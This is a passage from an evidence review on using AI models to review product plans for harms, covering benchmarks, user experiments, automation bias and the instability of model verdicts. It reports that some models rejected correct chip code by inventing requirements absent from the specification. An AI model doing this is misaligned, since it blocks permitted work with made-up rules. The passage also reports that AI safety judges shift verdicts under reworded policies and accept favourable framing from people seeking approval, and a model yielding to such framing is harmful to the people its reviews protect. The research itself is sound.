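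*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap. Models were up to 92% accurate in deciding whether to approve legal invoices, while experienced lawyers reached at most 72%. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company, so they have an interest in the result. The task is also very different from a risk review, because checking an invoice against billing rules takes little imagination.

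Of all these documents, a research proposal is probably the most like a product plan, because a committee checks it for possible harm to people before the work starts. However, the evidence is thin. *EthicAlly* (2025) mentions small early trials in which models flagged potential ethical issues in proposals, and says the field is in its infancy. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) summarises similar work and concludes that models can check proposals against guidelines and notice missing elements, but that complex ethical decisions need human expertise. Flagging an issue is much easier than finding one that the committee missed. The comparison with product plans is also limited because study participants, like users of the government systems in PIA-Bench, rarely get a chance to harm each other.

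Figures for both people and AI do exist for a simpler task related to research ethics. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) checked whether published papers on data visualisation stated that an ethics board had approved the work. For each year, one person and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking both checked the papers. In the clear disagreements over the 2025 papers, the person was right 14 times and the model 11 times. The researchers were judging their own work and did not do it blind, but anyone can check whether a paper contains such a statement.

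*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) used a model to extract attacks and defences from papers on mobile network security. The model found 125 items missing from the human list, and the researchers classified none as unsubstantiated.

The issues that AI adds seem most reliable when they can be checked against the document itself, as in these last two studies. The low share of valid HAZOP scenarios suggests that they are less reliable when the reviewer has to imagine an event that the document doesn't describe. This is only a guess, because the tasks and models differ so much. If it is right, AI would also be less reliable at finding potential abuse by other users, which the reviewer has to imagine too.

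### Security testers with and without AI

*Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 matched pairs of penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find flaws. In each pair, one tester could use a language model and the other could not.

As a group, the testers with AI found 104 distinct flaws, and those without it found 62. Both groups found 46 of these flaws, which leaves 58 that only the testers with AI found. These additions probably included serious flaws, since testers with AI found an average of 9.4 flaws rated high or critical, compared with 4.1 for those without it.

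However, the testers without AI found 16 flaws that the testers with AI all missed. Ten were rated high and one critical. The highest individual score also came from a tester without AI. A company that had hired only the testers with AI would have got a much better result overall but missed 11 serious flaws.

AI may have made the testers overlook those 11 flaws, if they followed its suggestions instead of exploring on their own. But the groups were made up of different people, and two groups without AI would also have found some different flaws. Without a second group that didn't use AI, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from AI.

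The results are encouraging for people who review plans with AI, but penetration testers have a big advantage because they can attack running software to check whether a suspected flaw is real. A product reviewer has to judge a harm that nobody can test yet.

### Testing against known flaws

Researchers can avoid disputes about what counts as a real risk by using a system whose flaws they already know. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues did this in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, using two applications that developers had deliberately made insecure for security testing practice. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had seven known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application, had 63.

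The researchers compared ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which derives threats from fixed rules rather than a language model. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions of each application, but not the list of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one reported threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

ThreMoLIA covered all seven flaws in AzureGoat, and Microsoft's tool covered four. For VulnBank, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 flaws from the basic description and 54 after the researchers added project documentation. With still more documentation it covered 52, including four missing from the previous list, so the two lists together covered 58. Microsoft's tool covered 35 and missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, all of which ThreMoLIA's best runs found.

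This is a good way to measure misses, and it could work for human reviewers too, but the study didn't include any. It also didn't count false alarms. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat with no matching flaw can still be valid, because there is no limit to the number of threats one could reasonably consider. That is true, but without a count of false alarms, a tool could improve its score just by listing more threats.

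A company could create a similar test by planting problems in product plans, for example by deleting a retention period or adding a feature that contradicts a promise on a help page. The results might overstate how well AI finds real problems. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Artificial bugs often change one visible symbol, which may make them easier to find than real bugs in code that looks plausible throughout.

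Skill at finding planted problems may not carry over to harder reviews. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), researchers trained a model on contracts with planted problems, then had it review contract clauses against checklists based on official commentary. The model found only about 24% of the points on the checklists. The checklists emphasised consequences for startups, such as how a clause might affect a later sale or stock market listing. To spot such a problem, a reviewer has to think about what the company will do next, which the clause doesn't mention.

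Plans for old products that later caused harm would make a more realistic test than planted problems. However, a model's training data may include accounts of the harm. Adamov and colleagues renamed both applications in case GPT-5's training data covered them, but a new name would do little to disguise a famous scandal.

### Estimating the risks that nobody found

Even when both reviewers miss a risk, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many such risks there are. In the earlier example, the specialist found 12 risks, the AI reviewer found 15, and nine were the same. The AI reviewer therefore found nine of the specialist's 12 risks, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the risks in the plan, its 15 findings imply a total of 20:

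estimated total = 12 × 15 / 9 = 20

Together, the two reviewers found 12 + 15 − 9 = 18 different risks, which leaves an estimated two that neither found. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

The formula assumes that a risk found by the specialist is no easier for the AI reviewer to find than any other risk, which is rarely true. Both are likely to notice that the app collects location data, and both may overlook a harm they would notice only by thinking like an abusive partner. Suppose the plan contains ten more risks that neither would think of. The two lists would still contain 12 and 15 risks, with nine on both, so the estimate would still be 20, but the true number would be at least 28.

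The VulnBank test shows this because the application is known to have 63 flaws. The two runs that used project documentation covered 54 and 52 of them. If their combined total of 58 counts every flaw that at least one run covered, they had 48 in common. The formula then gives an estimated total of 54 × 52 / 48, or 58.5. This estimate implies that the runs missed almost none, although they both missed five. Both runs used the same model, so they probably shared more blind spots than a person and a model would.

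For the penetration testers, the formula gives 104 × 62 / 46, or about 140 flaws. The two groups found 120 between them, which would leave about 20 unseen. The real number is probably higher, since both groups would have found the easy flaws.

Other errors push the estimate up. If three of the AI reviewer's six extra findings were false alarms, the correct calculation would be 12 × 12 / 9 = 16, not 20. If a strict judge matched only six of the nine shared risks, the estimate would rise to 30. The method is therefore useful only after someone has removed the false alarms and matched the lists carefully. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

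### False alarms in related tasks

The most detailed evidence on false alarms comes from Mahmud's study of chip code. He gave each model a specification and one piece of code, and asked whether the code was correct. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty pieces, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. They based some of these rejections on requirements that weren't in the specification. A product reviewer would make the same kind of mistake by demanding a parental consent screen that no law or company policy requires.

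The strongest model in that study, Claude Haiku 5.5, rejected only 1.8% of the correct code, so frequent false alarms are not inevitable. But chip code either meets its specification or doesn't, and a simulation can usually show which, whereas no test can prove that a feature in a product plan is harmless.

Models can also exaggerate real risks. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested how four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, judged the urgency with which organisations should deal with 384 known software vulnerabilities. All four tended to overstate the risk, and three produced more false positives than correct answers.

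In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models and a group of senior security experts rated the risk in 18 questions about standard scenarios. All five models differed significantly from the experts, and their ratings leaned towards low risk, while the experts were more cautious. A model with this tendency could find a danger that every human reviewer had missed and then rate it so low that nobody acts on it. A company can't assume that an AI reviewer will err on the side of caution, so it has to check on its own plans whether the model rates risks too low or too high.

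### Product lawyers and trust and safety staff

None of these studies compares an AI reviewer with working product lawyers or trust and safety staff on real product plans, though a public study that does may exist. The available comparisons from other fields are a poor substitute because an expert in military IT security doesn't have to know what a company has promised its customers, and a lawyer who checks invoices doesn't have to consider how one customer could use a product to hurt another.

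Companies that review many products have the data such a study needs, including old plans, the original reviews and some record of what went wrong after launch. But they have good reasons not to publish it. The plans may reveal unreleased products, the reviews may contain privileged legal advice, and a list of risks that staff missed would be very useful to anyone suing the company.

Researchers could instead start with public documents, giving the 73 system descriptions from PIA-Bench to several privacy specialists and to current models. Other specialists would then judge every extra finding without knowing its source. That would show how many of the benchmark's "false alarms" were real risks that the agencies missed, and whether a second specialist would have found them anyway.

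## Experiments with product teams that use AI to foresee harms

Product managers, designers and engineers think about a product long before a lawyer or safety specialist reads the plan, and most of them have no training in spotting harms. Several research groups have built AI tools to help them. Their experiments test whether people without expertise write better assessments when a model makes suggestions, rather than comparing AI with experts. One small but careful experiment found that the suggestions improved privacy assessments. The evidence on harassment, fraud and other harms between users is much weaker.

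### Privy: the same worksheet with and without a model

Privy, the privacy tool that Lee and colleagues built, has two versions that follow the same steps. The user describes the product, lists its intended and unintended uses, and works out what the product's AI must be able to do and what data it needs. The user then chooses from 12 types of privacy risk, such as surveillance or exposure, and describes how each chosen risk could arise and who it would harm. The last step is to plan how to mitigate the risks.

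The template version is a Google Doc that defines the 12 types of risk, and the user fills it in without help. In the LLM version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 can suggest uses and misuses of the product, and one example of each type. The researchers deliberately left some of the work to the user, who has to rate how relevant and severe a suggested risk is before including it. For mitigations, the model only generates questions. If a textbook tutor monitors students' learning history, for example, one question might be how students could limit or delete that data.

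Lee and colleagues recruited 24 people who had worked on consumer AI products but were not privacy experts, and randomly assigned 12 to each version. Each person assessed one of two hypothetical products, either an assistant that summarises online meetings from attendees' video and audio or a social media feature that lets people choose who sees a post by typing, for example, "+friends in music groups, -relatives". Participants had 25 minutes to describe the three risks they considered most important and 15 minutes to plan mitigations.

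Thirteen privacy experts then rated four assessments each on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), without being told which version had produced them.

| Statement the experts rated | LLM version | Template | β | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| The risk could do significant harm | 5.46 | 4.49 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
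| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 | 1.76 | 5.8 |
| The plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 | 2.51 | 12.3 |
| The plan fits this product | 4.96 | 3.46 | 2.04 | 7.7 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 | 1.65 | 5.2 |

The effect size β is the coefficient of an ordinal logistic regression, a method for ratings on a graded scale, and e^β is the odds ratio in the last column. If an expert had a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) of giving a risk from the template version at least a 5 for relevance, the odds for the LLM version would be about 7 to 1, or an 88% chance. The LLM version also did better on how clearly the risks were described (β = 2.39), whether the descriptions matched the chosen risk type (β = 2.10) and overall assessment quality (β = 2.45). With 12 people per version, the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but all these differences were statistically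 significant.

The ratings of the risks partly measure how well GPT-4.1 writes, because participants could copy its suggestions unchanged, and some did. A third group of assessments, written by GPT-4.1 alone, would have shown what the participants added. The experts rated whether a risk was relevant and how much harm it could do if it happened, but not how likely it was, so a dramatic but improbable risk could score well.

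The result for mitigations is more surprising, because the model only generated questions, and people had to answer them. Its questions may have been better than the template's, which were the same for every product. But the experts read each plan together with the risks, so well-written risk descriptions may also have made the plans look better.

### Relying on the suggestions and disputing them

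Participants often used the model to find risks they had overlooked. One said they would not have thought of surveillance, intrusion and insecurity unprompted, but "I know when I see them". Another read the model's list of uses for the audience feature and thought of one that wasn't on it, in which a user excludes a group from a post and forgets that somebody else may pass it on.

Others disputed what they read. One dismissed the advice to obtain consent as too obvious to count as a safeguard. Another found it hard to keep 7 to 12 suggested risks in mind at once, and warned that less experienced colleagues might think "sure, this looks good, and accept". To guard against this, one participant wrote down ideas before looking at the model's questions, and another checked that the risks they had thought most important beforehand were still in the assessment.

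These accounts show that some people used the suggestions critically, but not how often anyone accepted a bad one. People's own opinions are a poor guide to that. Across both versions, participants thought their plans would work against 78% of the risks, while the experts' average rating for effectiveness was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree". The two versions also got nearly identical usability scores, about 76 out of 100, although the experts saw a large difference in quality. Each person had tried only one version, so they could not compare the two. A company that asks its teams whether an AI tool is useful could easily have the same problem.

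### What Privy doesn't show

The experiment compares two aids for non-experts. No privacy specialist assessed the same products, so the results don't show that a product manager with GPT-4.1 does as well as a specialist. They also don't show how many risks people missed, because every participant reported exactly three, and someone could describe three serious risks well but miss a worse one.

The sessions did not test whether better assessments reduce harm after launch, because they ended when the assessments were finished and nobody launched either product. One participant pointed out that leadership would decide whether to act on a risk, work around it or ship the feature anyway. Another doubted that developers would pass such reports on, because a report would show what they had missed. The people in Privy's experiment were also assessing somebody else's product, and might have been less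 willing to find fault with their own, especially just before a launch.

### Earlier tools for wider harms

Privy's first prototype borrowed its workflow from tools for foreseeing a broader range of harms. One of the earliest was AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), which Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) report in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* that a user described an AI system and how it might misbehave, and GPT-3 helped produce short stories about the people this could hurt. Buçinca and colleagues evaluated AHA! by interviewing researchers in responsible AI.

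*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) added help with foreseeing harms to the software where people write prompts for AI applications. It shows news reports about similar AI incidents next to the prompt, and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, who could be affected and what harm they might suffer. In early interviews, none of the six developers without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

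The main experiment had 42 participants, all from Google. Each person first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then assessed a toxicity classifier with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined existing worksheets. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The average barely changed for people who had used the guide (−0.14). The suggestions therefore seem to have taught people something, although they were tested immediately afterwards.

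Farsight also led more participants to consider misuse and people who would never use the product. One participant noticed a shift from protecting the AI company to thinking about users, the habit a data protection assessment is supposed to instil.

The additional harms were no more likely or severe on average, but this finding is weak because the raters disagreed so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference in quality in either direction. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the study's authors, rated 989 harms, with three raters for each. Their average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. On a scale from 1 to 4, the three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.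 The experiment does show fairly reliably that people listed more harms.

Participants did not always welcome seeing more harms. Farsight offered no remedies, and one participant said that learning about possible misuse mostly made them anxious because they could do little about it. Another worried that a long list might use up people's limited "empathy quota" on the wrong problems.

### Which harms a model names first

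Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the models without any users. They collected descriptions of AI technologies from news articles, along with the harms the articles mentioned, and had four models each describe one harm in a single sentence for each of 514 descriptions. They gave GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, only a prompt. They had trained GPT-3 and Mistral-7B on harms from other news articles.

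Of GPT-4's answers, 99% were very plausible, but only 21% contained enough detail. They also covered a narrower range of harms than the news articles. About a quarter concerned economic harms such as job losses, compared with a tenth in the articles. None concerned harms from AI-generated content, such as scams with cloned voices or fake images that make it harder for the police to find abused children. Both models trained on news did name such harms, but 9% of one model's answers and 15% of the other's weren't harms at all.

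The missing category made up only about ten of the 514 harms in the news sample, and another category also included some deepfakes and fraud. GPT-4 might well have mentioned voice scams if allowed ten answers instead of one. The test therefore shows which harms an older model names first, rather than all those it can identify.

### RiskLens: ranking past incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a newer tool, uses retrieval and a learned ranking to find past incidents relevant to a product. Its collection contains 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, and 10,443 AI products from the website Product Hunt. A team enters its product and gets the five most relevant incidents, with a scenario for how something similar could happen with the product, risk ratings and possible mitigations.

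GPT-4o first sorts each product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the main user group. RiskLens then calculates a relevance score:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × text similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't. The weights β determine how much each match counts, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Of the eight features, the type of technology has the largest weight (1.178) and the way users interact with the product has the smallest (0.489).

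The ranker learned these weights from 50,000 pairs of products and incidents, using GPT-4o's ratings as the correct answers. GPT-4o rated each pair from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including whether the incident fitted the product's context. Tang and colleagues averaged the six ratings and converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1, so an average of 3 became 0.5.

They tested the ranker against a baseline that only measures how similar the two descriptions are as text. For 50 products that weren't in the ranker's training data, they compared the two top-five lists position by position. GPT-4o picked the more relevant incident in each pair without being told which method had chosen it. It picked the ranker's incident in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%.

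The ranker was trained to choose incidents that GPT-4o rates as relevant, and GPT-4o also judged the comparison with the baseline, which had no such training. A high win rate was therefore likely even if GPT-4o's relevance ratings differed from a safety specialist's.

The only protection against this is a small human check, in which one researcher judged 50 randomly chosen comparisons and a second verified the decisions. Their decisions matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases (κ = 0.71). If GPT-4o chose the ranker in 43 of the 50, in line with its overall rate, and all seven disagreements went against the ranker, the researchers would still have preferred it in 36, or 72%. So people would probably also judge the ranker better than the baseline. But these researchers designed the ranker, and the second reviewed the first one's answers instead of judging independently. A few outside specialists could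 settle the question in a day or two.

The ranker did almost as well on 150 later products, winning 85.3% of comparisons, but the test used the same judge. After interviewing users, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and the win rate rose to 91.4%. They had also rewritten the judge's criteria to reflect the interviews, so the two win rates aren't directly comparable.

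The interviews came from a study with 21 students and researchers familiar with AI. Participants drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One participant had started from a gut feeling and said that the incidents "made my decision feel more defensible". But the study had no control group, and only the participants rated the plans. People who spend an hour or two thinking about risks may well prefer their second attempt even without RiskLens.

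### Harassment, stalking, fraud and harm to children

There is very little evidence on classic trust and safety problems. Farsight, RiskLens and the test by Allaham and Diakopoulos all include some of these harms, but none reports separately how well its tool or models find harassment, stalking, fraud or harm to children. There is more evidence on privacy, where PIA-Bench has 451 risks documented by government agencies and Privy has ratings from 13 specialists.

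The available evidence is mostly examples. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens retrieved a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the baseline suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous challenge to a user. For a toxicity classifier, Farsight suggested that hate groups could use it to find recruits, which led one participant to think of moderators who might receive death threats from such groups. For a maths tutor, Farsight suggested that scammers could use it to explain complicated investment schemes to victims. Some participants found that idea useful, and others thought it was unrealistic.

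Privy also touches on these problems because it includes a question about who might exploit a product. One participant who used the template worried that managers would use meeting summaries to judge how engaged their staff were. This is a privacy risk, and it also involves one user using the product against another.

These tools also look for harms from AI, but the invented running app could let a violent man follow his former partner on a live map even if it contained no AI. A database of AI incidents might have no record of such a case. If it did, RiskLens could still rank it low, because the expanded ranker gives a shared vulnerable group a weight of 0.193, less than a quarter of the weight it gives a shared deployment setting, such as a mobile app.

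A proper test would start with plans for features such as live maps, private messages or payments between users. Trust and safety staff, and people who support victims of abuse, would list the ways someone could misuse each feature. The researchers would count how many of these misuses a product team finds with and without AI. They would have to report results for stalking, fraud and harm to children separately, because a tool could do well overall by finding only the obvious scams.

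### Automation bias: when a list guides attention

A list of suggested risks can draw a team's attention to more risks or limit it to those listed. The second effect is a form of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool did not flag.

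A model might wrongly tell the running app's team that the consent users gave last year covers live location sharing. If the team believes it, that is an error of commission, but a lawyer can later object to the claim in the assessment. The model might also leave out stalking. If the team stops looking for harms once it has worked through the model's list, that is an error of omission, and the assessment contains no claim about stalking for the lawyer to object to.

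After using Farsight, people listed more harms without help, which suggests that a model's suggestions can widen attention. But people who list more harms may still miss the same types of harm. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model's suggestions lead people to overlook other types of harm, but their experiment doesn't answer the question. Privy's experiment doesn't either, because both versions limited people to the same 12 types of risk. Researchers could test this by removing one serious risk from a model's list and checking whether teams that see the list name that risk less often than teams that have no list.

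The strength of the bias depends on the people and the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a product review, adding a risk that the model missed nearly always takes extra effort, because someone has to explain it and deal with it. The report also notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A team that gets good suggestions for its first few launches may therefore check later suggestions less carefully.

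Experts doing familiar work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had used online crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where domain experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is reassuring about a privacy lawyer who checks a model's findings, though less so about a product manager, who has a stake in the launch but little knowledge of the harms.

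Having people decide before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The Privy participant who wrote down ideas first did so without being asked, and suggested that the tool hold back its questions until users have recorded their own ideas. Another participant wanted fewer suggestions at a time. In the tool described in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), GPT-4.1 adds one risk at a time, in fewer than ten words.

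### Checking an AI's legal findings

In a controlled experiment published in July 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues measured how well people check AI recommendations in a legal review. The participants were 66 law students, so the results only approximate how practising professionals would do.

The students reviewed debt cases in which the person sued had not responded. A court can then rule for the company that bought the debt, but it must first check that the filing meets certain requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, and they miss some defects. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether.

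The assistant, based on GPT-4.1, marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages that support its answer. The students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. The half who saw the assistant's recommendations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time than the other half.

Readers can also use the published rates to calculate how many defects each group found. The table omits two other requirements because no case failed them.

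| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suit filed in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amounts requested match the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

Recall rose from 0.75 to 0.84, but six of the eight additional defects came from one requirement. False alarms changed more, falling from about 130 to about 70 on these five requirements. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases per requirement they accepted a wrong recommendation where students without AI had got the answer right. The benefit from correct recommendations outweighed this loss.

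Court staff might do better than the students because they know the task, or worse because they have less than half the time. The task was also unusually easy to check. A student could compare a quoted payment date with the filing in seconds, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking an answer was easier than finding it. Some questions about a product plan are as easy to check, such as whether it states how long the company will keep location data. But a reviewer cannot confirm from the plan that nobody will use the live map to stalk a former partner. The students also had a complete list of requirements, so the assistant could answer a question wrongly but could not leave one out, whereas a model that suggests risks for a new product can also miss a risk entirely.

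## Experiments that change the plan, the prompt or the run

A company can test an AI reviewer without knowing every risk in a plan. It has the model review the plan, changes one thing, runs the review again and compares the two verdicts. If the running app's team only moves the paragraph about its mapping vendor to the end, the risks stay the same, so the verdict should too. If the team lets strangers see the live map as well as friends, the verdict should change.

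Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, call these "should-not-change" and "should-change" edits. They made both kinds of edit to Chinese criminal cases and asked GPT-5.2 which statutes applied. When the edit altered a material fact, such as whether the defendant acted intentionally, the model scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer. A reviewer has to pass both tests, because one that clears every plan never reacts to an irrelevant edit, and one that answers at random often changes its verdict when it should.

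The experiments below use compliance documents, contracts, benefit claims and similar material, not product plans. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely than its size to hold in a risk review.

### Asking the same question again

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how much verdicts vary when the same request is repeated. Each of the 70 requests contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement from US guidance. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every request to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two days. At least one verdict changed in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service.

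These are the results for one day, using each developer's own service:

| Model | Requests with a changed verdict (of 70) | Requests with changed evidence (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 |

One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. It cited different studies in the same document for the two opposite verdicts. If product reviews varied like this, whether a launch went ahead would depend partly on which run the team got.

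Other tests found much more stability. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT (GPT-5) 100 questions about the EU AI Act three times each, and its answers scored 0.976 out of 1 for consistency. But a lawyer judged only 70% of the answers fully in line with the expected ones, which means many of the consistent answers were incomplete or wrong. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) reports five runs on each of three texts, with compliance scores between 0.88 and 0.95 for the compliant text and between 0 and 0.05 for the two with violations.

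The difference probably comes from the questions. Sillberg's mostly ask what the law requires, while Suzuki's model had to find evidence in a file and decide whether it was enough. A product review involves both, and answers are likely to be least stable on close cases. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 500 US appeals cases that had divided the judges, asking each model about each case 20 times. Claude 3.5 changed sides at least once on 10.6% of the cases, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how the models had weighed the arguments.

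Suzuki's remedy is to control the computer that runs the model. Commercial services process many customers' requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. He ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, with software that prevents these changes, and all 700 outputs were identical. When he turned the feature off and sent eight requests at a time, the verdict changed on 5 of the 70 requests. Suzuki's company built the system. He didn't measure whether its verdicts were right, so it could still miss the same risk every time.

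Taking a majority vote over several runs is easier, but it seems to achieve little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, had four models decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The models answered one such question on each of 93 contracts 12 times, with small variations in the request. Voting over three answers changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times for 76 contracts, but it was wrong on six of them, and voting could not correct those errors.

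A company worried about misses could instead keep every finding that appears in any run. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports runs of GPT-5.4 selecting relevant papers for a literature review, which can be combined this way. Two runs found 261 and 262 of the 316 relevant papers. Together they found 276, but raised 25 to 40 more false alarms than either run alone. Both runs missed the same 40 papers. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared only about nine, so a second run of the same model adds much less than a second reviewer should.

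### Rewording and reordering

To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway:

excess changes = changes after rewording − changes when rerunning the original

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions comply with a safety policy. They kept the actions fixed and reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning hadn't changed. For four small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewording produced up to 9.1 percentage points of excess changes in the models' verdicts. The most harmful edit for three of the four was moving the policy's exceptions into a separate section at the front.

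When the researchers made the policy more lenient, 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the models were clearly responding to the policy's content. These figures are hard to reconcile with Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to meaningful ones. But even if meaningless rewrites change only a few per cent of verdicts, that matters to a company with hundreds of reviews a month, because it could change some decisions just by tidying up its calibration table.

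A stronger model may largely solve this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdict no more often after an equivalent rewrite than on an unchanged rerun, though 31% of its changes were in clear cases. Weng and colleagues propose that developers of AI judges publish such figures alongside accuracy, and have released their test for others to run.

The order of the questions can matter too. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues asked 17 questions about each contract and put the one they were tracking either first or last. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of 90 answers when that question moved to the end, and 12 of those went from right to wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra changed only three each. The 90 answers cover 30 contracts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a company that uses a smaller model to save money should be careful about putting the most important question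 at the end of a long checklist.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. GPT-5.6 Terra changed seven of 90 answers when asked for all 17 answers instead of one, but it got 75 right both times because it corrected as many answers as it newly got wrong. A company that edits its review prompt therefore needs to compare the old and new verdicts for each plan.

Two studies of other tasks also found that changing a prompt's wording affects models' answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 AI judges on general tasks and found that, for almost every judge and task, rewording a prompt reduced agreement more than repeating it did. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models about the ordinary meaning of words, which courts consider when they interpret a legal text. When a negation was added to the question, the rate at which two large Llama models said that a term covered a case changed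 by 44 and 46 percentage points. Those models are old, and current ones may handle negation better.

### Framing by someone who wants approval

The person who writes a product plan usually wants to launch the product. They can press for approval openly, for instance by saying that the launch can't slip, or describe the facts favourably, for instance by writing that runners already share their routes and the live map only makes this faster. In AIReg-Bench, models rated some documents too leniently even without such encouragement.

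Open pressure may be easier to resist than other kinds. *GAIN* (2026) tested people and models in situations where a rule stood in the way of a goal and they could follow the rule, depart from it or escalate. People followed the rule 71.8% of the time without added pressure and 42% to 52% of the time with it. GPT-5 became more cautious under pressure, escalating 54% to 72% of the time, up from 31.3%. That is the safer reaction in a product review, although it gives specialists more work.

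Favourable descriptions seem more likely to mislead models. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several turns, found that models can accept a client's version of events as a premise and then find legal support for it. A lawyer reading the analysis may find nothing wrong with the law in it, because the error is in a premise the model did not check, such as the claim that live sharing is only a faster version of an existing feature.

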